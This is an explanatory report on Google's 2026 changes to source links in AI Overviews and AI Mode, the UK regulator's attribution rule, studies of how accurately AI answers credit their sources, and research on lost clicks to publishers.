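Google launched AI Mode as an experiment in March 2025 and later embedded carousels, rows of cards that the reader can scroll sideways, in its desktop answers. PPC Land's *Google enhances AI Mode with embedded links to boost web exploration* quotes Google's Robby Stein as saying the company had been "experimenting with how and where to show links". Google used much the same phrase in its post on the day of the UK ruling.

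### The five changes of 6 May

On 6 May 2026 Google announced five changes to the links in AI Overviews and AI Mode. It didn't say which countries would get them or when UK users would see them. PPC Land described the features as global, but Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* noted that Google had given no geography, language or timing for most of them.

**Suggestions for further reading** on other sides of the topic come at the end of many answers, so the reader has to scroll past the answer to find them. In Google's example, a search about how cities have added green space might lead to a case study of a restored stream in Seoul or a report on New York's High Line park.

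**Subscription labels** mark links to news publications that the reader subscribes to. Google's illustration shows the word "Subscribed" beside articles in an answer on a phone. For the labels to work, the publisher must first help its subscribers connect their subscriptions with Google. Otherwise, subscribers presumably see ordinary links.

**Previews of public discussions** show a short passage from a forum, a social media post or another first-hand account. Google adds the creator's name or handle, or the name of the community, beside the link. Someone who asks how to photograph the northern lights might see advice on exposure time from a photography forum, and could click through to the whole conversation. The reader sees the source's own words and name together, which is clearer credit than a newspaper gets from an ordinary inline link when Google paraphrases its reporting.

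**More inline links** appear next to the text they relate to. In Google's example, an answer about cycling the California coast links to a bike touring guide beside the bullet point on terrain and to a training blog beside the one on daily mileage. Readers can click these links without opening a panel. Of the five changes, this one improves attribution most, because it can show which page goes with which statement. Google didn't say how many more inline links it would show, or in what proportion of answers.

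**Hover previews** work only on desktop. When a reader points at an inline link, a small box shows information such as the site's name or the page's title. Google said people might hesitate to click a link if they weren't sure where it led. Phone users have to open a link to find out whose page it is, unless Google prints the site's name beside it.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026) noted that the site had already seen Google testing two of these changes, the hover previews and the names beside discussion links.

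### Preferred Sources, labels and carousels

Three weeks later, on 27 May, Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* announced that Preferred Sources now covered AI answers. A link in an AI answer could now be labelled "Preferred" if the reader had chosen that site in their search settings. Readers have been able to choose favourite sites since August 2025, but according to the website The Keyword, the labels had previously appeared only in Top Stories, the box of news articles on the ordinary results page. Any website that publishes fresh content is eligible, and readers had already selected more than 345,000 different sources.

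Shopifreaks' *Google adds preferred source labels and new carousels to AI Mode* (2026) reported that the labels were available worldwide and in all languages, whereas the reach of the 6 May features is less clear. However, Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search* observed that the labels seemed to appear only when the reader hovered over the sources section or looked at the panel on the right, so someone who read only the answer wouldn't have noticed that it drew on a favourite site.

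It was also unclear whether the Preferred Sources label marked links that Google showed because the reader had chosen the site, or links it would have shown anyway. Search Engine Roundtable raised this question in *Google Tests Preferred Sources Label In AI Mode Citations* (2026), when Google tested the label in AI Mode a week before the launch. Google's launch post described the labels as a way to spot links from chosen sources, which fits either explanation. The difference matters to publishers because a reader's choice earns the site an extra link only if it affects which links Google shows.

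The "Highly Cited" label, which Google announced on the same day, marks articles that many other stories have cited. Google also began to indicate when an article explicitly refers to one of them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & AI Overviews Add Preferred Sources & New Carousel* reports that Google told the site it was expanding the label to more article links on the search results page. The label may help a newspaper that broke a story stand out in the ordinary results, but it doesn't identify the source of anything in an AI Overview.

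Google also announced a carousel of timely articles for questions about developing topics. In its illustration, a search about "Super El Niños" produces brief AI-written context, followed by a prominent row of articles. A similar carousel would link to forums and social media when people search for other people's views. The reader can swipe through the cards and open one without expanding anything.

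Google announced the article carousel before the CMA's order but, according to Search Engine Roundtable, released it only in June and August. Many readers therefore probably first saw it after the ruling.

### More links after the ruling

Google's largest set of link changes since the ruling came on 15 October. Google said it would add more inline links and place them "higher up in responses more frequently" (Li, 2026, *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*). It also gave the links at the end of some answers image thumbnails and a more clickable design. These links form the "Dive Deeper" section, which appeared in AI Mode in November and seems to be a new version of May's suggestions for further reading. The article carousels would spread to more regions and languages, which Google did not name.

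Google was only testing two other features. One puts links to official websites in a section at the top of some AI Mode answers, with a note on why each could be useful. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, described it as one or two links to the right page for searches that deserve it, and showed an example about an airline refund. In the other, the clickable names on video results open a Search profile, a page about the publisher on Google, instead of leading straight to the publisher's site. According to Gangwar, Google offers these profiles only in the US, to creators with a sizable following.

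A reader who clicks a publisher's name and lands on another Google page must click at least once more to reach the publisher's site. Southern (2026) had already made a similar point in September about AI Overviews, whose link displays lead to different destinations, in *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web*. A count of links can therefore overstate how many lead out of Google.

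In October, Google claimed "continued and substantial increases" in inline links but did not say how often they appeared or how much their number had grown, according to *Google adds more inline links across AI Search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Outside data supports the claim that links increased. *Google AI Overviews Showing More External Links* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in September that the share of AI Overviews with external links had risen from close to 0% to over 25%. That measure can't include every kind of source link, because AI Overviews had shown source cards long before then. It probably counts a narrower type, such as links in the text that go directly to another website.

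However, the first link now seems to appear lower in AI Overviews, despite Google's promise to place links higher. In late November, *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the first inline link came in the first third of the answer in about 50% of cases, down from over 75% a few months earlier. Adding links near the bottom of answers that already had early links wouldn't explain the fall, because the first link would stay where it was. Google may have moved or removed early links, or it may have added low links to answers that previously had none. The second explanation would be better for publishers, because some answers would have gained a link without others losing one. The figure also covers only AI Overviews, while Google's promise covered AI Mode too.

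### The moving source cards

While Google was adding inline links, it kept changing the cards beside AI Overviews on desktop. Outsiders know about these changes mostly from screenshots that search specialists post. Google often shows different designs to different people, so a screenshot proves that a design existed but not how many people saw it.

Several of the autumn designs made sources less noticeable. On 8 September, *Google Testing Thinner AI Overview Citations Panel* (Schwartz, 2026) described a narrower panel that searchers might overlook. Three weeks later, *Google AI Overviews Testing Citations Cards At Bottom Again* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google was testing citation cards below the answer instead of beside it, as it had in September 2025 and March 2026.

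In late October, the cards went missing for some users. *Google Testing Dropping Citations Cards From AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Clark, who called the recent changes "brutal for websites" and said he was seeing far fewer of the two or three cards that Google used to show prominently. Schwartz tried for more than a day to reproduce this and couldn't. The cards sometimes loaded late for him, so he wondered whether there was a bug, but Google had not replied to his question when he published. Clark later said that Google had removed the cards from desktop completely, but because Schwartz had still seen them, it is safer to say that Google removed them for some users.

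On 11 November Clark spotted a test that moved the number of cited sites, with their icons, to the bottom of the AI Overview. *Google Placing Citation/Source Icons At Bottom Of AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) argued that this could make sources even harder to find. Hovering over the icons did display the full list of sources, which helps readers who are already looking for a source but does little for those who never reach the bottom.

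Six days later, Google brought the cards back and made them clearer. It now seemed to show three by default with no fade, so readers could see them without opening anything. Clark said this was the first update in a while to make the sources more visible than the default display, and that Google had "gone back and forth" in recent months.

On 24 November Google published a document on attribution in its AI features. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes it at length. The display options it lists include inline link icons, grouped source cards and expandable carousels with site names, small site logos and article titles. Google did not commit to any one of them. It said its systems balance relevance and quality with a clear layout and a diverse set of sources, so the design will probably keep varying.

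### One search, before and after

The two versions below use Google's example of a bike trip along the California coast to show how the changes could affect a reader. Both are reconstructions for a desktop computer, and few searches would produce every feature at once.

In April 2026, the reader asks about the route and gets an AI Overview with bullet points on direction, terrain and daily mileage. Most of the links are in the panel on the right, where the first card is clear and the others fade out. To find out who says the terrain is hilly, the reader opens the panel, reads the titles of several pages and clicks the one they guess covers terrain. If they guess wrong, they go back and try another.

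In late November, an AI answer about coastal cycling has a link right beside its bullet point on terrain. The reader hovers over the link, sees that it leads to a Pacific coast touring guide, and clicks once. A link beside the point on mileage leads to a training blog. Three source cards are fully visible on the right. If the reader had picked a cycling magazine as a Preferred Source and Google used it, the magazine's link might carry a label, though perhaps only in the panel. More articles on the subject may appear below the answer.

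On a phone, the link beside the text would still help the reader, but there would be no hover preview. If an answer's only inline links were near the end, the reader might be little better off than in April. The best version of the new design is much clearer than the old one, but Google has not said how often people see that version.

### Which publishers the features help

Inline links and hover previews can help any publisher whose page Google chooses to show. A small gardening magazine would benefit as much as a national newspaper, because neither feature requires the publisher to have a relationship with the reader. The same is true of further-reading links, although these may lead to pages that contributed nothing to the answer.

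"Subscribed" and "Preferred" labels favour publications that the reader already knows. They could be valuable to a newspaper with many loyal readers, and Abu-Fadel reports Google's claim that use of Preferred Sources had grown more than sevenfold since the start of the year. But a reader who has never heard of a publication won't see either label on its links. The labels also reflect the reader's preferences rather than whether the page supports the sentence beside it, so they add little to attribution as the UK rule uses the term.

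Other features favour particular kinds of source. The discussion previews give space to forums and social media, and the article carousels suit publishers that cover the news quickly. The section for official sites would send someone asking about a refund to an airline or a government department before a consumer magazine.

### Did the ruling cause the changes?

The table lists the main changes by date. "Not stated" means Google named no countries or that reports of a design don't show where it appeared.

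| Date in 2026 | Feature | Region | Before or after the ruling of 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Further reading at the end of answers | Not stated | Before |
| 6 May | "Subscribed" labels | Not stated | Before |
| 6 May | Previews of public discussions | Not stated | Before |
| 6 May | More inline links | Not stated | Before |
| 6 May | Hover previews, desktop only | Not stated | Before |
| 27 May | "Preferred" labels in AI answers | Worldwide | Before |
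| 27 May | "Highly Cited" labels on more ordinary results | Not stated | Before |
| June | Article carousels in AI Overviews | Not stated | Announced before, released around or after |
| August | Article carousels in AI Mode | Not stated | Announced before, released after |
| September | Tests of a thinner panel and of cards below the answer | Not stated | After |
| 15 October | More inline links, placed higher | Not stated | After |
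| 15 October | Thumbnails for links at the end of answers | Not stated | After |
| 15 October | Wider release of article carousels | More regions, unnamed | After |
| 15 October | Test of a section for official sites | Not stated | After |
| 15 October | Test of clickable names on videos | Profiles in the US only | After |
| Late October | Source cards missing for some desktop users | Not stated | After |
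| 11 November | Test of source icons at the bottom | Not stated | After |
| 17 November | Three unfaded source cards on desktop | Not stated | After |

The final order can't have caused the features Google launched in May. The January draft could have influenced them, since Google may have wanted to show that it was improving its links before the regulator decided. But Google had been experimenting with links in AI answers since 2024, and it had tested some of the May features before announcing them. Publishers in many countries were also complaining about lost traffic, which gave Google a reason to act that was unrelated to Britain.

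The order's effect on the October changes is harder to judge. They came after the order but before the duty took effect, when the CMA expected Google to be starting work. But most of them continued what Google had begun in May, with more inline links, redesigned links at the end and a wider release of the carousels, so Google might well have made them without an order.

The changes to the source cards are mixed evidence of Google's commitment to clearer links. A company moving steadily towards a legal standard of clarity would have little reason to make its source panel thinner or hide the cards from some users, even as a test. Google restored the cards only 16 days before the deadline, which could have been an effort to comply or an ordinary decision to drop an experiment that had gone badly. Google has given no public explanation that settles which it was.

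The order's influence is easier to see in what Google published for website owners. Google's 24 November document is titled "Attribution and factuality in Search generative AI features", the two subjects that the UK rule required it to explain by 3 December. Neither that document nor the click figures that followed on 1 December changed the links that readers see.

If people in the UK had received clearer links than people elsewhere, or received them first, that would be better evidence about the links, because the rule would be the obvious explanation. Google did launch its opt-out control in the UK first, but it announced none of the link features above specifically for UK users. In its first compliance report, Google may say which of these designs it counts as steps towards meeting the rule.

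## How does Google choose which sources to show, and does it credit them accurately?

Google writes an AI answer from pages it has retrieved, then links to pages to support the answer. The two sets of pages can differ, so a publisher can supply material for an answer and get no link. A page can also get a link beside a statement it doesn't support. In spring 2026, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the pages Google cited did not properly support about one in nine statements in AI Overviews, although limits in their method could account for roughly half of those cases.

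### How an answer gets its links

According to Google's guide for website owners, a page can be linked in an AI answer only if it is in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet. Its site must also be included in AI features in Search Console, which rules out sites that have used the opt-out control.

For an AI Overview, Google starts with the ranked results for the user's query and checks that they are relevant. It then gives the Gemini model snippets from those pages, according to the explanation of 24 November that Schwartz quotes. This could cause mistakes, since the model seems to begin with only part of each page. If the gardening magazine recommends pruning plum trees in summer but says much further down that newly planted trees are different, the snippet may leave out the exception.

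The model may also generate several related queries and run them at the same time to cover different parts of the question, a technique called query fan-out. Google gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might also search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". For the gardener in Leeds, it might look up plum tree diseases or how to prune a young tree. A page can therefore get into the answer by ranking well for a search that the gardener never typed.

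The model writes the answer from what it has found, and Google links to pages that support the text, a step it calls "corroboration". An earlier version of Google's guide *AI features and your website* said that its models identify more supporting pages while generating the response. So a linked page may not be the source of the information. Suppose a gardener asks for advice, and the model takes its answer from a magazine that paid a horticulturist to write it, but Google links to a garden centre that gives the same advice. The gardener can check the answer on the garden centre's site, but the magazine gets no visit or mention.

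Google then decides which supporting links to show, and may drop some for layout or variety. Sometimes it links to another page of its own search results instead. The trade publication Search Engine Land reported that Google's systems prioritize outside websites when Google is highly confident those sites will help the user. Google said people in its tests found the links to further results helpful. Even if they are, a link to a results page doesn't credit anyone for the sentence it is attached to.

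The opposite problem, crediting a source for a statement it doesn't support, can begin while the model is writing. The model may add something from its training that none of the retrieved pages contains. It may also misread a page, or combine two pages into a statement that neither makes. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, described a study of four other AI search engines by Liu and colleagues. Liu said it was unclear how often such models relied on what they had retrieved and how often they were "veering off and generating content from their own model". Corroboration should catch these errors, but only if Google requires a page that makes the same statement, rather than one merely on the same subject.

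### What Google tells publishers about its credits

Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, published nine days before the UK deadline, covers every subject the CMA wants explained, from how Google chooses links to how to report wrong or missing credits. It discusses the checks Google makes before showing an answer, its continuing evaluation of answers, and what publishers should do if Google misattributes their content. It also has sections on best practices for accurate attribution and on reporting problems.

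The new page is more informative about how sources are selected than Google's earlier statements. In 2025, Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* said AI Overviews present information "backed up by top web results". The new page distinguishes between the results used to write an answer and the links chosen to support it, so publishers can see that Google may use their pages in an answer without linking to them.

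But Google describes the steps without giving any weights or thresholds. If the magazine finds no link to its page, it can't tell whether Google failed to retrieve the page, used it but linked to someone else, or left out the link to keep the answer tidy. The magazine might fix a retrieval problem by improving the page, but it could do nothing about a layout decision. So the explanation helps publishers understand the process in general, but is much less help with a particular missing link. The UK rule does not require Google to add an error rate.

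Tech Policy Press reported that Google had also contracted raters to check the accuracy and grounding of answers to routine queries. Given the number of searches, raters can presumably check only a tiny sample. They can help Google notice recurring errors, such as misreading a certain kind of page, but they are unlikely to find a single misquotation of a particular magazine.

In its guide, Google asks site owners to help AI answers represent them accurately by correcting factual errors and updating their pages when information changes. This is reasonable advice for a site that still lists last year's opening hours, but it doesn't help a publisher when an AI answer misrepresents a page that was already correct.

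### Precision and recall in a five-sentence answer

Researchers use two measures of how well an answer credits its sources. Citation precision is the share of links that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims that have at least one supporting link.

Suppose the gardener gets the five-sentence answer below, which contains four source links. (The answer and the sites are invented.)

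| Sentence | Linked page | Does the page support the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Prune plum trees in summer. | Gardening magazine | Yes |
| | Fruit grower | Yes |
| Fungal disease is then less likely to get into the cuts. | Gardening magazine | Yes |
| Remove no more than a third of the growth. | Garden centre | No, it only discusses buying trees |
| Prune young trees in spring. | None | |
| Clean your tools before you start. | None | |

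Three of the four links support their sentences, so precision is 3 / 4, or 75%. Two of the five sentences have a supporting link, so recall is 2 / 5, or 40%. The extra link on the first sentence raises precision but not recall, because that sentence already had a supporting link.

Google could raise precision to 100% by removing the garden centre's link, but recall would stay at 40% and the gardener would be no better able to check the answer. It could also reach 100% by showing a single safe link and leaving everything else without a source. If it added good links to the last two sentences, recall would rise to 80% and precision to 5/6, or about 83%. If the added links went to pages that were about plum trees but didn't support those sentences, recall would not change and precision would fall to 50%. Google's promise of more inline links could therefore make its credits more or less accurate,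 depending on which pages it picks.

An answer can score well on both measures and still be false, because the linked page may be wrong. An answer with good scores can also credit the wrong publisher. If the model took the first sentence from a blogger whom Google didn't link to, precision and recall would be the same. An outside researcher can compare an answer with its links, but usually can't see which pages the model read.

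### Which sources Google picks

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a Washington University study, examined both the choice of sources and the accuracy of the answers. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the study ran 55,393 trending queries from servers in Virginia, using a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches would not affect the results. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of the queries (13.7%), and for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions.

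The typical AI Overview cited eight pages. Almost 30% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Xu and colleagues conclude that Google's AI Overviews draw on a pool of sources distinct from that of its ranking algorithm. That may be too strong, because query fan-out, in which Google runs several related searches for one question, could produce the same pattern. An article on the second page of results for "should I prune a plum tree" might come first for "silver leaf disease plum", and Google could truthfully call it a top result. Either way, publishers can't tell from their position in the ordinary results whether they will get a source link.

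Google's choice of sources was otherwise fairly good. Xu and colleagues scored websites on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, based on expert and public ratings, on which Reuters gets 1 and Facebook about 0.41. Pages cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary first-page results. Posts from social media, forums and video sites made up 14% of the cited pages but 41% of the first-page results. Cited pages that didn't appear in the first-page results scored slightly higher than those that did.

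Aral, Li and Zuo had reached the opposite conclusion earlier in 2026, finding that AI Overviews cited less credible sources than traditional search did. Xu and colleagues suggest that the cruder categories in that study may explain the difference. But their own scale covers only about 60% of the cited pages and concentrates on news sites, so it may have no score for a small gardening magazine.

Google also spread its links in AI Overviews more widely than its ordinary results. The 100 most cited sites received 57% of the AI Overview links, while the top 100 sites in the ordinary results took 71% of the places. This gives smaller publishers some chance of a link, but not a regular one, since more than half of the 7,479 cited sites appeared only once in 40 days.

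### How often the cited pages support the answer

To test accuracy, Xu and colleagues used an AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to break the AI Overviews into 98,020 separate factual claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. The model sorted the claims into five groups:

- **Clear** (84.6%): a cited page directly supports the claim.
- **Vague** (4.4%): the pages support it only in broader terms.
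- **Ambiguous** (1.4%): the pages conflict.
- **Incorrect** (2.7%): a cited page contradicts the claim.
- **Omitted** (7.0%): no cited page mentions it.

The last three groups make up the 11% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. In one example, an AI Overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, although according to a cited page the spacecraft would only loop around it. In another, Google told users that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of the cited pages mentioned.

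Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts, and their final judgment matched 98 of them. This makes the labels fairly trustworthy, but the 11% could still be too high. The researchers did not collect the text of social media and video pages, so they may have marked some claims as unsupported when a YouTube video supported them. If every doubtful claim in answers that cited such pages was supported, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather answers were also hard to check, because Google took live temperatures from a data feed and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

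The method also makes Google look better because Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all of an answer's cited pages together, not just with the link beside it. If the magazine supports a sentence but Google puts the garden centre's link there, the claim still counts as supported. The audit is therefore close to a measure of recall for the whole answer, not precision, so it can't show how often an individual inline link is right.

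The credibility of an answer's sources had almost no relationship to how faithfully the answer represented them (a correlation of about 0.045, where 1 would be perfect). Support was highest for health, at 94.8%, followed by politics at 93.7%. The study has no separate category for news, and just over half of its queries were about sport, so news publishers can't treat the overall figure as the error rate for their own work. The study also covered only searches made from the US.

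#### A harsher test of short factual questions

The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes a New York Times analysis of 4,326 searches. The analysis used SimpleQA, an OpenAI test made up of factual questions with known answers, and found that AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026.

The share of Google's AI answers that were correct rose from 85% in October to 91% in February, but the cited pages supported the correct answers less often. Search Engine Land reported that 37% of the correct answers in October were "ungrounded", meaning that the cited pages did not clearly back them up, and that this rose to 56% in February. The share of all answers that were both correct and supported therefore fell from about 54% (85% × 63%) to about 40% (91% × 44%).

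Google told The Deep View that the analysis had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong target answers and doesn't reflect what people search for, and that the analysis used one AI model, HallOumi, to grade another. Wrong target answers are a good reason to doubt the accuracy figures, but they matter less for grounding, because a reader can see whether a page supports a statement without knowing if the statement is true. The objection about unrealistic questions is fair, but it doesn't apply to the trending searches that Xu and colleagues used.

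The two results, 56% and 11%, are closer than they look because the Times analysis judged whole answers, while Xu and colleagues judged single claims, of which the average AI Overview contained about 13. An answer with one unsupported claim out of 13 has a low error rate by claim but is still not fully supported. Counted by answer, only 42% of the AI Overviews in the Washington University study had support for every claim, so 58% had at least one unsupported claim. The similarity to 56% is probably a coincidence, since the questions and definitions differed. But both analyses suggest that people who check every statement in an AI Overview against its sources will quite often find one that the sources don't support.

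Google collected none of this evidence, and all of it predates the UK ruling and the link changes that began in May. Google has since put a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, into Search, so the current error rate could be higher or lower. Both analyses tested only AI Overviews. Google says AI Mode may use different models and techniques and show different links, so AI Mode could credit sources more or less accurately.

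### Why a link can be easy to see and still be wrong

Google can make a link larger, move it closer to the text or add the site's name without changing whether the page supports the sentence. In one error from the Times analysis, an AI Overview responding to a search about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma linked to an appropriate source, the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, but falsely stated that the hall had no record of inducting him. A hover preview with the organization's name would have made that link clearer, but might also have made the false statement more convincing.

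Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check the answers by clicking the supporting links. Readers who do this can catch a wrong credit, but they have to open the page and find the relevant passage, which removes much of the convenience of a written answer. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that assesses technology for families, objects that Google puts the burden of evaluating sources on children who are still learning how.

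Inline links make accuracy more important. A panel of eight sources suggests only that the pages are related to the answer, but a link directly after "remove no more than a third of the growth" suggests that the linked page gives that advice. If it doesn't, Google has attributed specific advice to a publisher that never gave it, and a gardener who damages a tree may blame the publisher. However, a wrong inline link is easier to spot and report than a wrong entry in a long list, because it is clear which sentence the page was supposed to support.

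Some errors harm publishers in ways that clearer links can't repair. According to the marketing agency Something Inc., a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that falsely tied two publishers to fraud and misleading subscription schemes. None of the pages Google cited contained the accusations. The court reportedly treated the AI Overviews as new statements by Google, not as neutral summaries of search results. The publishers needed Google to remove the false statements.

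## Do clearer links bring readers back to publishers?

Clearer links may bring publishers some extra readers, but no published test shows that they replace the readers lost to AI answers. In a randomised experiment in early 2026, AI Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by almost 40% on the searches where they appeared. To make up for this loss, source links would have to attract several times as many clicks as they did then. Visits to publishers' sites from Google were still falling in the summer, after Google had begun adding more links.

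### Clicks with and without an AI Overview

The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center, a US research group that recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Pew reported in *Google users are less likely to click on links* that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to search pages with an AI Overview, but on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source link in the AI Overview itself on only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

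An app on each participant's device sent Pew the address of every page they visited. In April, Pew reran the participants' 68,879 searches, and 18% produced an AI Overview. Because Google's answers change, some participants may have seen a different page from the one Pew recorded weeks later.

The 1% figure could be slightly too low or too high. Pew collected only the first three source links in each AI Overview, so it could have missed clicks on a fourth. But if a page appeared in both the AI Overview and the ordinary results, Pew counted any click on it as a click on the source link.

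A bigger problem is that Google shows AI Overviews more often for some kinds of search than others. In Pew's data, 60% of searches that began with a question word produced one, compared with 8% of one- or two-word searches. People who type "bbc weather" want to visit a website, while people who ask when to prune a plum tree want a fact. The two groups would probably click on links at different rates even without AI Overviews.

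Pew's researchers tried to allow for this when they reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). Their statistical model took account of the length and wording of each query and how often each person tended to click. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high with an AI Overview on the page, although the gap narrowed a little for longer queries. The researchers say they can't show that AI Overviews caused the difference, because they observed people's searches without controlling what Google showed them.

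The search-software company Ahrefs compared click-through rates for 300,000 keywords in March 2024 and March 2025. According to PPC Land, it estimated that AI Overviews reduce clicks on ordinary results by 34.5% to 54.6%. This estimate is also observational, so other factors may explain part of the reduction.

### An experiment that removed AI Overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested cause and effect in an experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and asked them to install a browser extension. For 374 people, chosen at random, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual, and the remaining 295 got AI Mode for every search. Each person took part for about two weeks in January and February 2026.

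Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, the control group, which saw the overviews, made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, while people who were not shown them made 0.61. AI Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by about 38%. The share of searches with no outside click was 72% with an AI Overview and 54% without one.

On searches that would not have produced an AI Overview, the two groups clicked at almost the same rate (0.63 and 0.66). This makes it much more likely that the AI Overviews caused the difference on the other searches. The counts include clicks on source links, so the 38% loss already accounts for the readers those links sent to publishers.

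Agarwal and Sen posted the paper on 3 April and revised it on 17 June, according to PPC Land, and the revised estimate is 39.8%. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* describes additions that strengthen the result, including a rotation of the assignments after the first two weeks. People then clicked less if they began to see AI Overviews and more if they stopped seeing them.

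They also found that the losses came mainly from searches for information. Google produced AI Overviews for 53% of those, but for only 15% of searches for a particular website and 6% of searches by people who wanted to buy or do something. Clicks didn't measurably change for the last two types of search, although the samples were smaller. A gardening magazine that publishes advice is therefore more at risk of losing clicks than a shop that sells plum trees.

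Websites would also lose more clicks if Google showed AI Overviews more often. Across all searches, including those without an AI Overview, the control group made 0.52 outside clicks per search, about 19% fewer than the 0.64 in the group with no AI Overviews.

People in the AI Mode group made even fewer outside clicks, at 0.36 per search. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, which, if anything, overstates the figure. They treat the result as exploratory because many people in this group dropped out or bypassed the extension, and those who stayed may not be typical.

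The experiment has other limits. All the participants used desktop computers, and phones have less room to show an answer and ordinary results together. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiment ended three months before Google's May 2026 link changes, so it measured the effect of AI Overviews with the older links.

### A smaller loss at Wikipedia

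The other good evidence about cause comes from Wikipedia. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the US in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until at least 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to compare visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. Each comparison covers about half a million pairs of articles, with monthly data from December 2023 to December 2024.

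After May 2024, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that this amounts to about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia a month. These percentages come from the 27 October 2026 version of their study. Other researchers, including Xu and colleagues, have quoted a loss of about 15% from an earlier version.

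Wikipedia's 5% loss and the experiment's 40% loss measure different things. The experiment's figure covers only searches with an AI Overview, while Wikipedia's covers all visits from search engines, including visits from countries where Google hadn't launched the feature. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If the whole loss fell on American readers, their visits from search would have dropped by roughly 12% to 14%. Google also showed AI Overviews for a smaller share of searches in 2024.

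The comparison assumes that visits to the English, German and French articles would have changed in the same way if Google hadn't launched AI Overviews. Those visits moved closely together in the five months before the launch, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

Wikipedia is a useful case for judging source links because it gets so many of them. Pew found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the three sites that AI Overviews cited most often. Wikipedia still lost readers, which suggests that source links don't easily make up for lost clicks.

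Reddit may have done better. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Zhang and colleagues that found more comments, and more people commenting, in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews. They suggest that Reddit is unusual because it often gets a source link but doesn't typically rank among the top ordinary results for many searches. The link can give such a site a new place near the top of the page. A site that already ranked first has much less to gain from a source link and more to lose from an AI answer that appears above its ordinary result.

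### Where the largest losses come from

The analytics company Authoritas estimated in 2025 that a site ranked first for a particular search could lose about 79% of its traffic from that search if an AI Overview appeared above it. Press reports often say that a top-ranked site loses 79% of its traffic, but the estimate covers only traffic from that search.

In their experiment, Agarwal and Sen found a lower number for a similar situation. When an AI Overview appeared at the top of the page, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search, about 48% fewer than the 0.23 it got when the extension removed the Overview. No other position lost as many clicks.

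DMG Media, the owner of the Daily Mail, told the CMA of an even larger loss, with click-through rates falling by as much as 89% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is the worst case, so DMG Media's average loss was presumably smaller.

Some publishers have suffered severe losses. Xu and colleagues mention the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after its traffic fell by 90% following the launch of AI Overviews, and the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue. They also cite a survey of premium publishers by the trade body Digital Content Next, but losses this large were not typical there. The median publisher's visits from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down 10% from the year before.

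Xu and colleagues found display advertisements on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited, so a publisher that loses a click often loses money. In the experiment, by contrast, AI Overviews did not measurably change clicks on Google's own sponsored links.

### What publishers' traffic figures show

Many figures on publishers' visits from Google come from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for news sites and other publishers. Google Search sent 33% fewer visits to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The data appeared in an annual report by the university's Reuters Institute, which also surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries. They expected visits from search engines to fall by another 43% over three years.

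Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*, reported that visits from Google Search to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep a drop as the year before.

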